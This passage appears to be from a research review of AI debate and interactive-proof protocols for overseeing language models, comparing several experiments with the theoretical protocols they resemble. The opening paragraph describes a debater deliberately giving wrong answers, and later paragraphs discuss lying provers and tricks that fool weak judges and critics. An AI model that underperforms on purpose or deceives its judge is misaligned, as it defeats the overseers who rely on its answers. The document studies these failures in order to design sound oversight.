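A debater who deliberately plays badly could undermine any of these protocols. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested a simple version by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and in one case wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A goal that a model acquired in training might be harder to train away than an instruction in its prompt.

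It is also unclear how hard Bob needs to try. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this without training any models. For each of 28 questions in programming, logic and formal mathematics, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then favoured those that did best with a weak judge. Favouring the solutions the judge rated highly reduced accuracy on the programming questions. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this, but choosing the most effective critiques had no detectable further benefit. The group considers this result inconclusive because the samples were too small to reveal a modest effect.

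In preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, by contrast, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because choosing among 50 solutions can only select tricks that the model already uses occasionally, while long training can produce new ones that work on a fixed critic. If this explanation is right, Bob has to keep learning for as long as Alice does.

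### How the experiments compare with the proven protocols

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a setup closer to an interactive proof with one prover. The prover answers a science question and supports its answer with three to five claims. A smaller model then accepts the proof, rejects it or challenges the most suspicious claim, for up to 12 turns. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the verifier accepted 77% of the answers without any revision, and 84.2% of those were right. With GPT-5.4 as prover and a smaller version of it as verifier, the verifier accepted only 43%, but 97.6% of those were right. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, acceptance by some weaker pairs was not a useful sign that an answer was right. Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees of interactive proofs do not transfer, because a language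 model can miss errors or reject sound arguments.

Li and colleagues also point to the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model for mathematics that Shao and colleagues released in 2025. In that training, one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The second level of criticism was added for the same reason that Irving and colleagues moved from criticism to debate in 2018.

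The table matches each kind of experiment with the protocol it most resembles.

| Experiment | Closest proven protocol | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Debates about a hidden text | The 2018 debate | The judge weighs two whole cases |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | The 2018 debate | The judge weighs two whole cases, and the debaters have no training in debate |
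| Elasky and colleagues | A short debate with a critic | The critic may agree, and both sides can win |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | A two-turn debate | The judge rules on the final answer instead of a disputed step |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A three-turn debate | The critics do not narrow the dispute to one step |
| Sedoc and colleagues | An interactive proof with one prover | Nothing limits the chance that a false claim passes |
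| Guan and Hou | Prover-estimator debate | Labels for the subclaims replace the estimator's bets |

Most of these debates end with a verdict on the whole question, rather than repeatedly splitting a claim until one small point remains, and none checks whether an argument is stable. Their results therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems. They do show how current models behave in simpler games, which helps in deciding what a practical protocol has to guard against.

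Guan and Hou's experiment appears to be the only published attempt at prover-estimator debate. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the prover bets against the estimator's estimates. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator directly on another model's verdicts about the subclaims. They did not test whether small errors on the subclaims could reverse the verdict on the main claim.

Their prover also hardly changed during training, even though its average reward stayed negative or near zero. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. Their data fit a simpler explanation at least as well: models with at most eight billion parameters could not split a claim into relevant parts or judge those parts. They list model size as a limitation and say their results do not refute the protocol. Training the largest model for 120 rounds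 took four days.

No test of Li and colleagues' protocol seems to have appeared in the two months since its publication. It should be easier to try, because Bob follows a fixed sampling rule. When a majority vote combines the answers, an ordinary program could play his part, so only Alice would need training and the two sides would not have to reach an equilibrium together. But the reward for honesty would be small. In the example with three levels of two-thirds majorities, a lying Alice can still win 63 debates out of 64, so training would depend on a difference in win rate of less than two percentage points.
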